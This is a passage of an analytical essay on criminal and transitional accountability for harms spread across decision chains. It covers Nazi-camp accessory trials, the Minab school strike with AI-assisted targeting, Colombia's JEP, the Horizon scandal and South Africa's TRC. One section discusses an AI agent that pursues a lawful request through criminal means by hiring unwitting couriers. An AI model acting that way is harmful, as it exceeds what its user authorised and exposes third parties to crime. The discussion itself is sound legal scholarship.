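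Oskar Gröning's case settled that, under German law, support work at a death camp can make someone an accessory to murder. At Auschwitz he counted the money the SS took from prisoners and sometimes guarded luggage on the ramp where they arrived. In 2015 a court in Lüneburg sentenced him to four years as an accessory to 300,000 murders. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in 2016, reasoning that the Nazi leadership could order the murder of Hungary's Jews in 1944 because it had staff ready to do every job this required, including his.

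Irmgard Furchner worked from 1943 to 1945 as a civilian typist for the commandant of Stutthof, a concentration camp near Danzig. Unlike Sobibor, Stutthof had purposes other than killing. In 2022 a court in Itzehoe convicted her as an accessory to 10,505 murders and five attempted murders. It gave her a suspended two-year sentence under juvenile law because she had been 18 and 19 at the time of the crimes. Her lawyers argued that typing letters was ordinary office work. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2024, when Furchner was 99, holding that ordinary work becomes criminal assistance when the worker knows that it serves someone whose aim is to commit crimes.

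Many people object that these trials punished minor participants at the end of their lives, long after more powerful ones had escaped. Gröning died before he could begin his sentence. A change in the law in 1968 had made it impossible to prosecute many of the officials who organised the murders from desks in Berlin. The objection is fair but mainly about delay. If the courts had accepted Bauer's argument in the 1960s, the defendants would have been middle-aged, and many of their superiors would still have been alive to stand trial too.

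The judgments also remove one obstacle created by the problem of many hands, because prosecutors no longer need to connect one person's work to one death. Prosecutors must still prove knowledge, as they did with Furchner, whose judges found that she knew about the killings. An approver who believes that nearly everyone on a list is a fighter has no comparable knowledge. The judgments are of little use in prosecuting people who took part in a mostly lawful process and failed to notice where it went wrong.

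### Applying the law to Minab

No public evidence shows that anyone involved in the Minab strike knew the building was a school. The law of war still requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile that duty with a strike on a fixed building that relied on data many years old. A breach of this duty makes the United States responsible under international law, but it does not automatically make any officer a war criminal. Rona explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters of the ICC's list of war crimes deliberately left out the failure to take precautions because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment. Rona helped draft a companion document that defines those crimes in detail.

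Prosecutors would therefore have to prove a crime such as attacking civilians or launching an indiscriminate attack, and lawyers disagree about what state of mind these crimes require. Just Security relies on Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge. On this view, an officer who believed the outdated label did not intentionally attack a school, even if that belief was careless.

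Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, can be enough for a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the customary law of war this way, as did the Yugoslav tribunal in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. In April 2026, more than 100 American experts in international law took a similar position on the Minab school attack. The American military usually reads "wilfully" as "deliberately". After its aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the violations war crimes because it reserved that term for intentional acts.

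The Rome Statute sets a stricter test than the Yugoslav tribunal did, so both sides can be right about the law they cite. The ICC has no jurisdiction over the strike because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. If Americans involved in the strike ever face trial abroad, it will probably be in a country whose courts can try foreigners for war crimes committed elsewhere. Those courts will apply their own country's test, so the argument for recklessness is stronger there than it would be at the ICC.

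Proving recklessness would still require evidence of what particular officers knew. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo argues that a failure to verify can be so gross that it is itself evidence of intent or recklessness, and judges do draw such inferences. But unless the software logged a warning, the record won't show whether an officer noticed the date of an image and went ahead, which is reckless, or was exhausted and never thought to check it, which is negligent.

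Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state broadcaster's account of CNN's reporting, says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. If one of those warnings covered the school, whoever bypassed it could not plead ignorance of the risk. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the AI system Maven recommended the site. That would not excuse the officer who accepted the recommendation, but it could make a claim of honest mistake more believable.

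Command responsibility is of limited help to prosecutors. According to Just Security, it would require a commander who knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but for military commanders it is enough that they should have known in the circumstances. Both tests also require a crime by a subordinate, and there may not have been one if everyone below the commander honestly relied on the old label.

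Rona sees a more direct route in American law. The War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that armies must take all necessary steps to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, and Rona argues that a school can count as one. The act allows the death penalty when victims die, so there is no time limit and a future administration could prosecute. Rona also thinks the people who set the policies are more exposed to prosecution than those who fired the missiles. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had publicly dismissed "stupid" rules of engagement, but prosecutors would have to show that such statements changed the rules and that the change led to the strike. However, the 1907 rule does not mention schools, and an American court might well require proof of intent.

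#### Dereliction of duty

Dereliction of duty, a more modest charge, best fits the known facts. It is an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out, deliberately or through neglect. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. Just Security considers this the most realistic basis for prosecuting individuals. An officer whose job was to confirm that a target was current, and who copied the old coordinates without looking, could be guilty.

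The charge, however, covers only people in uniform, which excludes Palantir's engineers and any civilian analyst who left the database uncorrected. Prosecutors must also tie the failure to one person's duty, and the lawyers who reviewed the target may have followed their procedures correctly. Even when someone dies, the maximum sentence is about two years. More serious charges are a poor fit because, as Kumar notes, the military code contains no specific war crimes. Prosecutors would have to use ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter, which were not written with targeting errors in mind.

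### Treating the tool as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt command responsibility by treating a targeting tool as a "digital subordinate". Commanders must train their subordinates, intervene to prevent crimes and punish those who commit them. For a tool, training would mean designing and testing it to respect the law of war, intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary, and any punishment would fall on the people responsible. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since each controls part of what the tool does. Any of them who should have known that the tool would cause unlawful attacks could then be guilty.

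Applying command responsibility to software has the advantage of giving people a reason to learn how the tool fails, because it tests what they should have known. But software cannot intend anything, so it cannot commit the crime that command responsibility requires. Calling a procurement officer a commander also stretches the idea of effective control a long way. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could make these changes without a new treaty, but judges who did so would be creating a new crime of negligent supervision of software, and that decision should be made by legislators.

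Their second proposal treats the tool as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people around it as accessories. It relies on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. But the judges convicted Katanga because he knew what the fighters intended to do to the villagers, and a developer can't have that kind of knowledge about a tool, which has no intentions.

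Both proposals also depend on proving what people knew, or could have known, about the tool's errors. Lavender provides an unusually clear example, because Israeli officers reportedly knew that it was wrong about one time in ten. If a commander approves 100 names at that error rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that every name is correct is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027,

or about 1 in 38,000. The commander therefore knows, almost for certain, that the list includes people who are not fighters, without knowing which ones they are. A defence lawyer would answer that every method of identifying fighters makes mistakes, and that the law asks whether the attackers did what was feasible to check each target. That is a good answer for a commander who ordered careful checks and a poor one for a commander who knew the error rate and allowed 20 seconds for each name.

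Such a figure will often be missing. A tool that did well in tests may fail on outdated records, and the commander may never have seen the test results. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how the software worked at the time of the attack if it has changed since.

Other lawyers think the existing rules are adequate. In Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer argue that AI creates no responsibility gap in the law of war, because developers choose the training data, commanders decide how to use the tool, and operators must verify each target. Giving up control is also a decision, and may itself break the law. Bo's account of targeting software supports them. Planners choose which datasets the software uses and can set it to flag old information, so if it runs on outdated images, that is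 because of how somebody set it up. Bo expects the difficulty to be tracing the error, because the software's workings are opaque and much of the evidence is secret.

This position is convincing about duties but less so about crimes. Wiese and Langer mostly discuss the responsibility of states, which must pay compensation whether or not any individual is guilty. The law does have a gap for individuals, because killing civilians through an honest but careless mistake is generally not an international crime. AI did not cause this gap, which already existed when people chose targets from paper maps.

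### AI agents that direct people, and companies as defendants

An AI agent can also involve an unwitting person in a crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses agents that hire people for physical jobs through online platforms, including RentAHuman. Suppose an AI agent pays a courier to collect a parcel, and the courier doesn't know it contains stolen goods. In law, the courier is an innocent agent, and whoever knowingly used the courier is the perpetrator. A user who told the AI to arrange the theft is therefore guilty, but if the user asked for something lawful and the AI used a criminal method to do it, there may be nobody with a guilty mind.

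Krook would hold both users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, create separate offences for deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards, and make developers liable for harm to the public. Strict liability seems harsh for the courier, who knows less than anyone else involved. Requiring recklessness would be fairer, and would still cover a user who gave an agent a credit card and ignored signs that the agent was breaking the law.

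Prosecutors who charge a company don't have to find one guilty employee, but the ICC can try only individuals. National laws differ on whose knowledge counts. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. That rule would help prosecute a vendor where one engineer knew about a flaw and another knew how customers were using the tool, though other American courts have resisted combining employees' knowledge when a crime requires intent. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law of 2007, the test is instead how senior managers organised the work, and a company can be guilty if their gross failures were a substantial part of what caused a death. The law also covers many government departments, but it exempts military combat.

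## Choosing whom to prosecute

Prosecutors can seldom charge everyone they could lawfully convict. By the late 1990s, Rwanda's prisons held about 120,000 people suspected of taking part in the 1994 genocide. The ordinary courts were trying little more than a thousand a year, and at that rate trying them all would have taken about a century. A government in that position can limit trials to a few suspects, simplify trials so that it can hold many more, or offer lighter treatment to suspects who confess. Each option leaves some victims without a full trial of the person who harmed them.

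### Criteria for selection

Suppose soldiers have murdered 3,000 civilians and prosecutors can afford only one trial. They could charge the general who demanded more kills from every unit, because hundreds of people acted on that demand. They could charge the captain whose company carried out the largest massacre. They could charge a sergeant who murdered three people the same way 2,000 others were murdered, so that the trial would show how most of the victims died. Or they could charge a soldier who photographed himself beside a body, because a court would almost certainly convict him.

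Prosecutors choose whom to charge by four criteria: seniority, gravity, representativeness and strength of evidence. Senior people can be hard to convict, because a general who ordered the killing of civilians probably never put the order in writing. Choosing the gravest crime may mean a trial about the largest massacre that reveals little about people whom soldiers killed one at a time. When a sergeant's three murders are chosen as a representative case, the families of other victims may not accept it as a substitute for their own. Prosecutors who ignore the strength of the evidence lose, but relying on it favours charges against people who were violent in front of witnesses. The West German demand for proof of individual acts had this effect in the Nazi camp cases.

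Many courts combine the criteria by prosecuting only the people "most responsible", meaning those who played the decisive part. A court can read this to include a sergeant without whom the murders could not have happened, even though the phrase suggests seniority.

### A few trials or a million

The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda concentrated on the genocide's leaders. The founding rules of the special courts for Sierra Leone and Cambodia limited them to prosecuting those most responsible. Rwanda itself instead tried about a million people in community courts called gacaca. The costs in the table are approximate.

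| Court | What it judged | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN tribunal for Rwanda | 76 people | More than $1 billion | More than $13 million per person |
| Special Court for Sierra Leone | 9 people | $300 million | $33 million per person |
| Khmer Rouge tribunal, Cambodia | 3 people | $330 million | $110 million per person |
| Gacaca courts, Rwanda | Nearly 2 million cases | $50 million | $25 per case |

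Three convictions are very few for a regime under which about 1.7 million Cambodians died. Cambodia's prime minister, a former Khmer Rouge commander, openly opposed further cases. A rule that limits a court to trying those most responsible gives a government that wants to avoid more trials a legitimate-sounding reason to stop early.

The Rwandan government turned gacaca, a village practice for settling disputes, into a system of about 12,000 courts that operated from 2002 to 2012. Neighbours elected the judges, who had only brief training, and anyone at a hearing could speak. Defendants had no lawyers. Those who confessed received shorter sentences and could serve part of them as community service. About two-thirds of the cases concerned looted or damaged property. The remaining 640,000 or so concerned violence, far more than any other system of genocide trials has handled.

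The courts were inexpensive, but less fair as a result. In its 2011 report *Justice Compromised*, Human Rights Watch described judges who took bribes, people who made accusations to settle private scores, and witnesses who were afraid to speak for the defence. It also objected that the courts did not hear cases about killings by the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the army that ended the genocide and has governed the country since. Although the courts tried a million people, they were still selective, because the government had decided whose crimes they would examine.

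### How Colombia's court groups crimes and selects defendants

For years, Colombian soldiers killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call these deliberate killings "false positives". The soldiers had a target to meet, though no software was involved. According to JEP's *Hoja de datos Subcaso Antioquia* (2023), a court fact sheet about one army brigade, commanders treated combat deaths as the only indicator of success. Units that produced deaths received rewards, and soldiers who did not risked punishment, transfer or dismissal. Some soldiers met the demand by luring poor young men from other towns with offers of work.

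The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is a temporary court set up under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. It judges members of both sides. EUAA's *Special Jurisdiction for Peace (Jurisdicción Especial para la Paz, JEP)* explains that the court takes representative cases and does not try to cover every crime.

*La primera sentencia adversarial de la JEP* (2026), a bulletin from the Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, an association of human rights lawyers, describes how the court groups crimes into patterns before it considers individuals. Investigators compare how the killings happened, who the victims were, where they died and what the killers wanted. Similar acts form a pattern if they recur for a reason and not by coincidence, and there is no minimum number. The judges then ask what each defendant contributed. When cases are tried one by one, a colonel can blame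 a subordinate for a false combat report, but that explanation is much less plausible if the colonel's battalion filed dozens of them.

Investigators began with six parts of the country and worked up from individual killings to the battalions and brigades behind them. According to Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 71*, a later national phase started with the highest ranks and worked down, using the facts that the regional cases had established.

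In November 2026 the court announced the results of that national phase, which Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports. The court had established how, when and where soldiers killed 2,702 people in 1,625 incidents between 2002 and 2008. That is about two in five of the 6,402 killings in its well-known earlier count for the same years. Its broader count of victims, which combines official databases with reports from victims' groups, reached 7,961. This count covers 1990 to 2016, so comparing it with the earlier one does not show how much the known toll has grown.

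Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) has charged far fewer people than took part in the crimes. By September 2025 it had indicted 251 people in all its cases, including those against the FARC, according to Justice Info's *Colombia* (2025). Radio Santa Fe's *JEP confirma sanciones propias impuestas a 12 exintegrantes del Batallón ‘La Popa’* (2026) reports that the court's appeal judges ruled in July 2026 that rank is not the only test of who is "most responsible". People in the middle of the hierarchy, and even those who carried out the killings, can qualify if they made an essential contribution to the most serious and most representative crimes. The 12 men in that case were five officers, four non-commissioned officers and three ordinary soldiers.

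People whom the court does not consider most responsible can avoid punishment, but they have to earn it. In June 2026 the court ended the prosecution of 35 soldiers from one battalion who had told what they knew and joined restorative work with victims, according to El País' *JEP extingue la acción penal a 35 militares vinculados a falsos positivos* (2026). Ending a prosecution this way is more useful than an ordinary decision not to prosecute, because the victims' families get information in return.

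### Confession or trial

The court adjusts the sanction for those it selects based on how early and how fully they acknowledge responsibility. One artillery battalion, La Popa, provides an example of each outcome.

| When the defendant acknowledges responsibility | Sanction | Example from La Popa |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 to 8 years of restricted liberty outside prison, with work that benefits victims | Twelve men, with about five and a half to eight years each, in a case about 135 killings |
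| Late, but before judgment | 5 to 8 years in prison | Juan Carlos Figueroa, commander in 2004 and 2005: 6 years and 3 months, for 38 killings |
| Never | 15 to 20 years in prison after a conviction | Publio Hernán Mejía, commander in 2002 and 2003: 20 years, for 72 killings |

Mejía's silence only partly explains why the two commanders received different sentences. His battalion killed nearly twice as many people during his command, and the judges found that he had designed and run the scheme. The judges also gave his failure to contribute any truth as one reason for imposing the maximum sentence.

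The standard of proof also depends on whether the defendant acknowledges responsibility at the start. If they do, the court needs only sufficient grounds to believe that the crime happened and that the defendant took part. If they deny it, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

In a hypothetical case, a colonel expects six years of restricted liberty for confessing at once, six years in prison for confessing late, and 18 years in prison if convicted at trial. The colonel thinks a year of restricted liberty is half as bad as a year in prison, so confessing at once is as bad as three years in prison. If the chance of conviction is p, going to trial means an average of 18p years in prison.

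| Chance of conviction (invented) | Confess at once | Confess late | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 25 per cent | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 50 per cent | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A defendant is better off confessing at once than going to trial if the chance of conviction is above 3/18, or about 17 per cent. For a late confession, the threshold is 6/18, or about 33 per cent. A colonel who puts the chance at 25 per cent is better off confessing at once, but is better off going to trial once only a late confession is possible. The offer works only if defendants believe that prosecutors can win. This is one reason the court needs strong evidence of patterns even though most of its defendants confess.

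Confession has other drawbacks, such as disgrace and the anger of former comrades. If the colonel considers these as bad as four years in prison, confessing at once is as bad for him as seven years in prison, and the threshold rises to 39 per cent. Generals have more reputation to lose and are further from the killings, so they should be more inclined to refuse. The acceptance rates fit this, though the numbers are small. Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 90* reports that 12 of the 15 men charged in the La Popa case acknowledged responsibility, and the news site Monitoreamos reports that 24 of the first 26 charged in the Casanare region did too. Three of the ten generals whom the court identified in November 2026 had already made clear that they would not acknowledge responsibility.

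The same arithmetic could lead an innocent person to confess. A colonel who did nothing wrong but fears a 20 per cent chance of conviction faces an average of 3.6 years if he goes to trial and three if he confesses. Álvaro Uribe, who was president from 2002 to 2010, accuses the court of making soldiers admit crimes they did not commit. He has an obvious interest in the question, but the incentive exists, and the lower standard of proof makes it more worrying. The best protection is to demand information that only a participant could have, such as the location of a grave.

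### The court's decisions in 2026

The first two judgments, in September 2025, concerned seven former FARC leaders and more than 21,000 kidnappings in one case, and the 12 men from La Popa in the other. Victims, defendants and state bodies brought 31 challenges. The appeal judges decided these in July 2026, which made both sets of sanctions final, according to El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026). The judges changed some of the soldiers' terms because the lower court had not applied the proper criteria: the gravity of the crimes, each man's part in them, how promptly and fully he told the truth, and what he had promised to do for victims. They also removed torture and persecution from the La Popa convictions because the lower court had added those crimes without following the required legal procedure. This correction was fair, since defendants can't sensibly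 decide whether to confess if the court may later add to the crimes they confessed to.

In June the court sentenced Germán León Durán, a retired lieutenant colonel, for 31 killings and disappearances. His term is five years, nine months and a day in prison (Publimetro Colombia, *JEP condenó a teniente coronel (r) a 5 años de cárcel*, 2026). He denied responsibility in 2022 but accepted it in March 2025, before prosecutors filed their accusation.

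León Durán was an approver. *JEP condena al coronel retirado Germán León Durán por «falsos positivos»* (Radio Santa Fe, 2026) reports that his signature on an operations order put the battalion into action. He told the victims' families that by giving the order, "I opened the door for this to happen". He also said he had deliberately skipped the checks he was supposed to make, because he put his career first. Radio Santa Fe reports that 94.8 per cent of the results his battalion claimed under his command were illegitimate, and Publimetro Colombia gives 98.4 per cent. On either figure, almost any serious check would have exposed the scheme. His confession also gave direct evidence of why he signed, which is usually missing in cases against approvers.

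Figueroa's sentence followed in October. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026) lists 11 further obligations, including handing over operational diaries, naming other people who may have taken part, and helping to find the missing. Figueroa told the families that he had to answer for the authority he held, the information he received and what he failed to prevent, as well as for what he had ordered. The same points are worth raising with anyone who supervises a decision chain.

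On 13 November the court sentenced five former soldiers for crimes around the town of Dabeiba that left 35 victims between 1997 and 2007. *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (Europa Press, 2026) reports terms of five to six years without prison, while *JEP condena a cinco exmilitares por falsos positivos en Antioquia* (Crónica del Quindio, 2026) reports five and a half to six and a half. The men's statements helped investigators recover 77 bodies, of which families have received 17. These recoveries are the strongest evidence that the court's bargain gives victims something of value, because no trial could have forced the men to say where the bodies were.

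Six days later the court identified ten retired generals as most responsible for spreading the killings across the country between 2005 and 2008. Seven must now decide whether to acknowledge responsibility. The other three, including Mario Montoya, a former commander of the army, had refused to do so, and their cases have gone to the court's prosecution unit.

### Objections to the lenient sanctions

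Many victims consider eight-year sentences without prison far too lenient for thousands of kidnappings. Íngrid Betancourt, a politician whom the FARC held for six years, planned to challenge the sentences before an international court, according to El Cronista's *Colombia dicta primera sentencia restaurativa contra exmilitares por crimenes de guerra*. The court that imposed the sentences also let the former guerrilla leaders stay in politics. Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 88* raises a narrower objection, that the work the court ordered from them includes nothing specific for victims of sexual violence.

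Other Colombians seem to share the victims' doubts about leniency. Justice Info describes two surveys, five years apart, in which the political scientists Sandra Botero and Juan Carlos Rodríguez Raga asked more than 1,500 people about an imaginary killer who received house arrest and cleared landmines. More respondents favoured prison than favoured this punishment.

The JEP (2025) replied that the FARC leaders had never answered to the ordinary courts for these crimes, 92 per cent of which had gone unpunished. María Camila Moreno, who heads the Colombian office of the International Center for Transitional Justice, argues in the center's *Complying with JEP Rulings Is an Obligation of the Colombian State* (2026) that much of the justice happens before sentencing, when victims hear the people who harmed them admit it in public.

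No available sentence could have been proportionate to 21,000 kidnappings. Eight years amounts to a little over three hours per kidnapping, and even 60 years would amount to only about 25 hours. The FARC had also refused to accept prison, so the alternative to leniency was probably more war. This reasoning does not apply to the soldiers, whom the state could have imprisoned without a peace agreement. The case for leniency toward them depends on the truth they provide and on treating both sides alike, so it is weaker for a soldier who reveals little.

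The critics are easier to agree with about enforcement. The first FARC judgment did not say where the seven leaders would have to stay, although the peace agreement required a defined area. Bermúdez Liévano (2026) reports in *Colombia* that the appeal ruling's stated aim was to clarify this "vague" judgment, and Moreno says there are now timetables and measures of compliance. Funding is still uncertain. The national auditor estimated that the first sanctions could cost up to 500 billion pesos, or about 26 billion for each of the 19 people, though much of that would pay for projects that benefit victims. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, opposed the court during his campaign. Montes Arias (2026) notes in *Las sentencias de la JEP quedaron listas* that his government will decide whether to make the sanctions a priority or leave them unimplemented. If the work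 is never done, the critics will be largely right that the defendants escaped punishment.

### Operation Olympos

British police face a smaller version of the same choice. Operation Olympos, a national investigation led by the Metropolitan Police, is examining possible crimes connected with Horizon, the Post Office's ordinary accounting software. It had 15 suspects by December 2026, or about one for every 67 people with Horizon convictions. The criteria for selecting whom to prosecute favour different choices.

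| Criterion | Whom it favours charging | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Directors of the Post Office and senior managers at Fujitsu | Proving what each of them knew |
| Gravity | People behind the cases that sent subpostmasters to prison | Different people investigated, prosecuted and gave evidence |
| Representativeness | People who made subpostmasters pay for unexplained shortfalls | Demanding money under a contract is not normally a crime |
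| Strength of evidence | Witnesses and lawyers whose statements to courts conflict with documents | It leaves out everyone who never had to make a statement |

The police have concentrated on perjury and perverting the course of justice. Perjury means making a statement on oath that one knows to be false or does not believe to be true. Perverting the course of justice covers acts such as hiding evidence with intent to mislead a court. Both offences suit the evidence because investigators can compare what a person told a judge with the emails that person had already read.

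This approach has another justification besides convenience. A bug in Horizon produced a false shortfall, but a subpostmaster went to prison only because people at the Post Office took the case to court and the court did not learn about the bugs. Anyone who knowingly concealed the bugs made an essential contribution to the imprisonment, and would probably count as most responsible under the Colombian test too.

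Only about one in ten of the people eligible for redress has a conviction. Most of the others lost money, a business or their health without any criminal court hearing false evidence about them. Perjury charges therefore cover the gravest harm in the scandal but not the most common. Prosecutors could explain this and describe the wider harm when they present their cases, as the Colombian court does when it describes patterns of crime.

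### Whether selection reaches the designers

Perjury does not cover whoever left Horizon without a way to dispute a figure, or whoever decided to treat unexplained shortfalls as subpostmasters' debts. Australia's anti-corruption findings on Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, also concerned two officials who misled others about the scheme, not the idea of averaging income. A lie is easier to prosecute than a design because it has an author, a date and a document that contradicts it, while a design usually emerges from many meetings, and most of the people who attended believed, or can say they believed, that it was lawful.

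Colombia has gone further. Its case against the ten generals concerns how they used their positions to spread the practice when the army treated the number of combat deaths as its main measure of success. The case was possible because investigators had spent years connecting thousands of killings to units and commanders, and because the result of the system was murder, which nobody could mistake for a lawful policy with unfortunate side effects.

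Even there, the court has mostly selected members of the army for prosecution. Civilians wrote the 2005 defence ministry directive that set payments for information leading to the capture or killing of guerrillas, but the court cannot compel civilian officials to appear. It invited former presidents Uribe and Juan Manuel Santos to give their accounts voluntarily, without accusing either of them (Falah, 2026, *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*). A group of human rights organisations had already called for the ordinary courts to pursue senior officials (Espacio de Litigio Estratégico, 2023, *Justicia ordinaria debe avanzar en investigación y sanción a funcionarios*).

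Prosecutions over a harmful AI tool are more likely to follow the British pattern than the Colombian one, unless the tool was part of an obvious crime. In the benefits department, the manager who set the cut-off at 70 has probably committed no offence. But that manager could face charges for telling a court that the tool made no mistakes after reading a report that one demand in ten was wrong. If prosecutors pursue only the lies, managers have a reason not to find out how often their tools are wrong, because a manager who never asked for such a report would have nothing to conceal.

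## Truth commissions and public inquiries

A truth commission or public inquiry does not have to find that anyone committed a crime, so it can study a procedure that hurt thousands of people even if everyone who designed it acted lawfully. In the case of Horizon, the Post Office's ordinary accounting software, an inquiry can consider whether the Post Office should have treated unexplained shortfalls as debts, which a perjury trial will not decide. But a commission or inquiry cannot punish anybody, and the way it gets its evidence can make later prosecutions harder.

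### How a truth commission works

A truth commission's mandate fixes the period and the kinds of abuse it will examine. South Africa's *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995) created a commission to give "as complete a picture as possible" of gross human rights violations during the apartheid conflict, defined as killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment between March 1960 and May 1994. The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani objected that this definition left out forced removals and pass laws, which were official policy and harmed millions of Black South Africans. An inquiry into the benefits department would make a similar mistake if it looked only for staff who had broken the rules.

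Murphy notes that commissions' powers vary. Some can summon witnesses, and a few can grant amnesty. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could do both. It could compel people to answer even when the answer would incriminate them, but prosecutors could not then use the answer against them, a protection called use immunity.

The commission then collects testimony. According to USIP's *Truth Commission*, about 21,000 victims testified in South Africa, some 2,000 of them at public hearings. Investigators checked what they could, and the commissioners made findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court's. People facing criticism had a right to be told beforehand. Former president F. W. de Klerk went to court just before the report came out in October 1998, and the commission blacked out its finding about him. A report usually ends with recommendations,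 which a government can ignore.

### Amnesty in exchange for disclosure

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Report of the Amnesty Committee* sets out the conditions for amnesty. The act had to fall within the set dates and have a political objective connected with the conflict, and the applicant had to disclose all the relevant facts. Killing for personal gain or out of spite did not qualify. Applicants did not have to apologise. For gross violations of human rights, the committee held a public hearing at which victims could testify.

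Once the committee granted amnesty, nobody could prosecute the applicant or sue them over the act. Victims also lost their claims against the applicant's employer, including the state, and could rely only on official reparations, which came late and were small. The families of several murdered activists challenged the law, including the family of Steve Biko, who died in police custody in 1977. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996, reasoning that perpetrators would have little incentive to tell the truth without amnesty.

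One of the bargain's two serious flaws was that applicants had to tell everything about the incidents they applied for, but nothing about any others. A police officer who had taken part in three killings but expected investigators to discover only one could confess to that one and not mention the others. The committee thought the law left it no choice, but accepted that the criticism was serious.

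The amnesty process also failed innocent people who had been convicted, because applicants could not receive amnesty for a crime they denied committing. After the 1992 massacre at Boipatong, some of the convicted men admitted their part and went free, while others who appeared to be innocent stayed in prison. The committee could only recommend that the president look at their cases.

USIP counts 7,112 applications, of which the committee granted 849, or 12 per cent, and refused 5,392. This rate is a poor measure of how strict the committee was with political offenders, because many applicants were ordinary prisoners hoping for release. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission explains that the committee turned down obviously criminal cases at the outset with a standard letter.

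#### The missing prosecutions

Prosecutors were supposed to pursue people who had not received amnesty, and the commission gave them about 300 cases. By May 2024 they knew of only 159, according to Polity's *The NPA doesn’t know how many TRC cases it should be investigating* (2024). They had finalised 21 and were still investigating 137. The amnesty committee had refused amnesty to the policemen who interrogated Biko, but nobody has stood trial for his death.

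The law made these cases harder by barring prosecutors from using what even unsuccessful applicants had disclosed, or any evidence found because of it. But this cannot explain why prosecutors lost track of half the cases. Dumisa Ntsebeza, a lawyer and former member of the commission, reviewed the prosecutors' work in 2023. He recommended an inquiry into political interference between 2003 and 2017, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *NPA on steps to investigate and prosecute cases*. *NPA accused of failing constitutional duties in apartheid-era crime cases* (Leshoro, 2026) reports his testimony that prosecutors had neglected clear legal duties.

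He was speaking to that inquiry, which President Cyril Ramaphosa set up in May 2025. Sisi Khampepe, a retired judge who once sat on the Amnesty Committee, leads it. *‘Bodyguard of lies’* (Thamm, 2026) describes the 82-page statement that former president Thabo Mbeki gave the inquiry in October 2026, in which he denied interference and blamed the prosecutors. Khampepe's report is due on 18 December 2026, according to The Citizen's *Ramaphosa extends Khampepe Commission to December*.

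Whoever was responsible, the threat of prosecution behind the amnesty offer was rarely carried out. A general who ignored the commission usually ended up no worse off than an officer who confessed to murder on television. Colombia's graded sanctions avoid part of this problem because the court that offers lenient terms also tries the people who refuse them.

### Hearings on business, medicine and the judiciary

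The Truth and Reconciliation Commission also held hearings on people who had sustained apartheid without committing violence. It lists six such hearings, on health, law, the media, business, prisons and religious bodies. They are the part of its work most relevant to decision chains, because many of the people they covered had signed, supplied or approved something.

The district surgeons, state doctors who examined prisoners, were in much the same position as an approver. McMaster University's *References to History South Africa Report* (2021), which collects passages from the commission's report, includes findings that doctors covered up deaths and beatings. Two doctors who saw Biko in detention failed to record his injuries properly, and one agreed that the police could drive him more than 1,000 kilometres to a prison hospital. He died the next day. The police needed a doctor's approval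 to make the journey look acceptable, and a doctor who refused might have saved him.

The commission distinguished three degrees of business involvement in apartheid. Some companies, particularly in mining, had helped shape apartheid policy. Others sold the state goods or services they knew it would use for repression. The rest profited from doing business in a society organised by race. By this scheme, a vendor that sells a risk score to the benefits department is in the third group. It moves into the second group if it keeps supplying the score after learning that the department is billing people who owe nothing.

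Judges refused to attend and sent written submissions instead, arguing that answering questions in public would damage their independence. The commission criticised this but did not summon them. The argument protected the people with the most freedom to refuse. Judicial independence is a good reason not to question a judge about a pending case, but a much weaker reason for a whole profession to avoid explaining why it had enforced apartheid laws for decades.

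Other institutions attended the hearings but often admitted little. The commission reports that critics faulted many of them for not acknowledging their complicity, although some hearings led professions to begin reforming themselves. Institutions had little to gain from speaking frankly, since they could not apply for amnesty and few of their members had committed crimes that required it.

### A randomised trial in Sierra Leone

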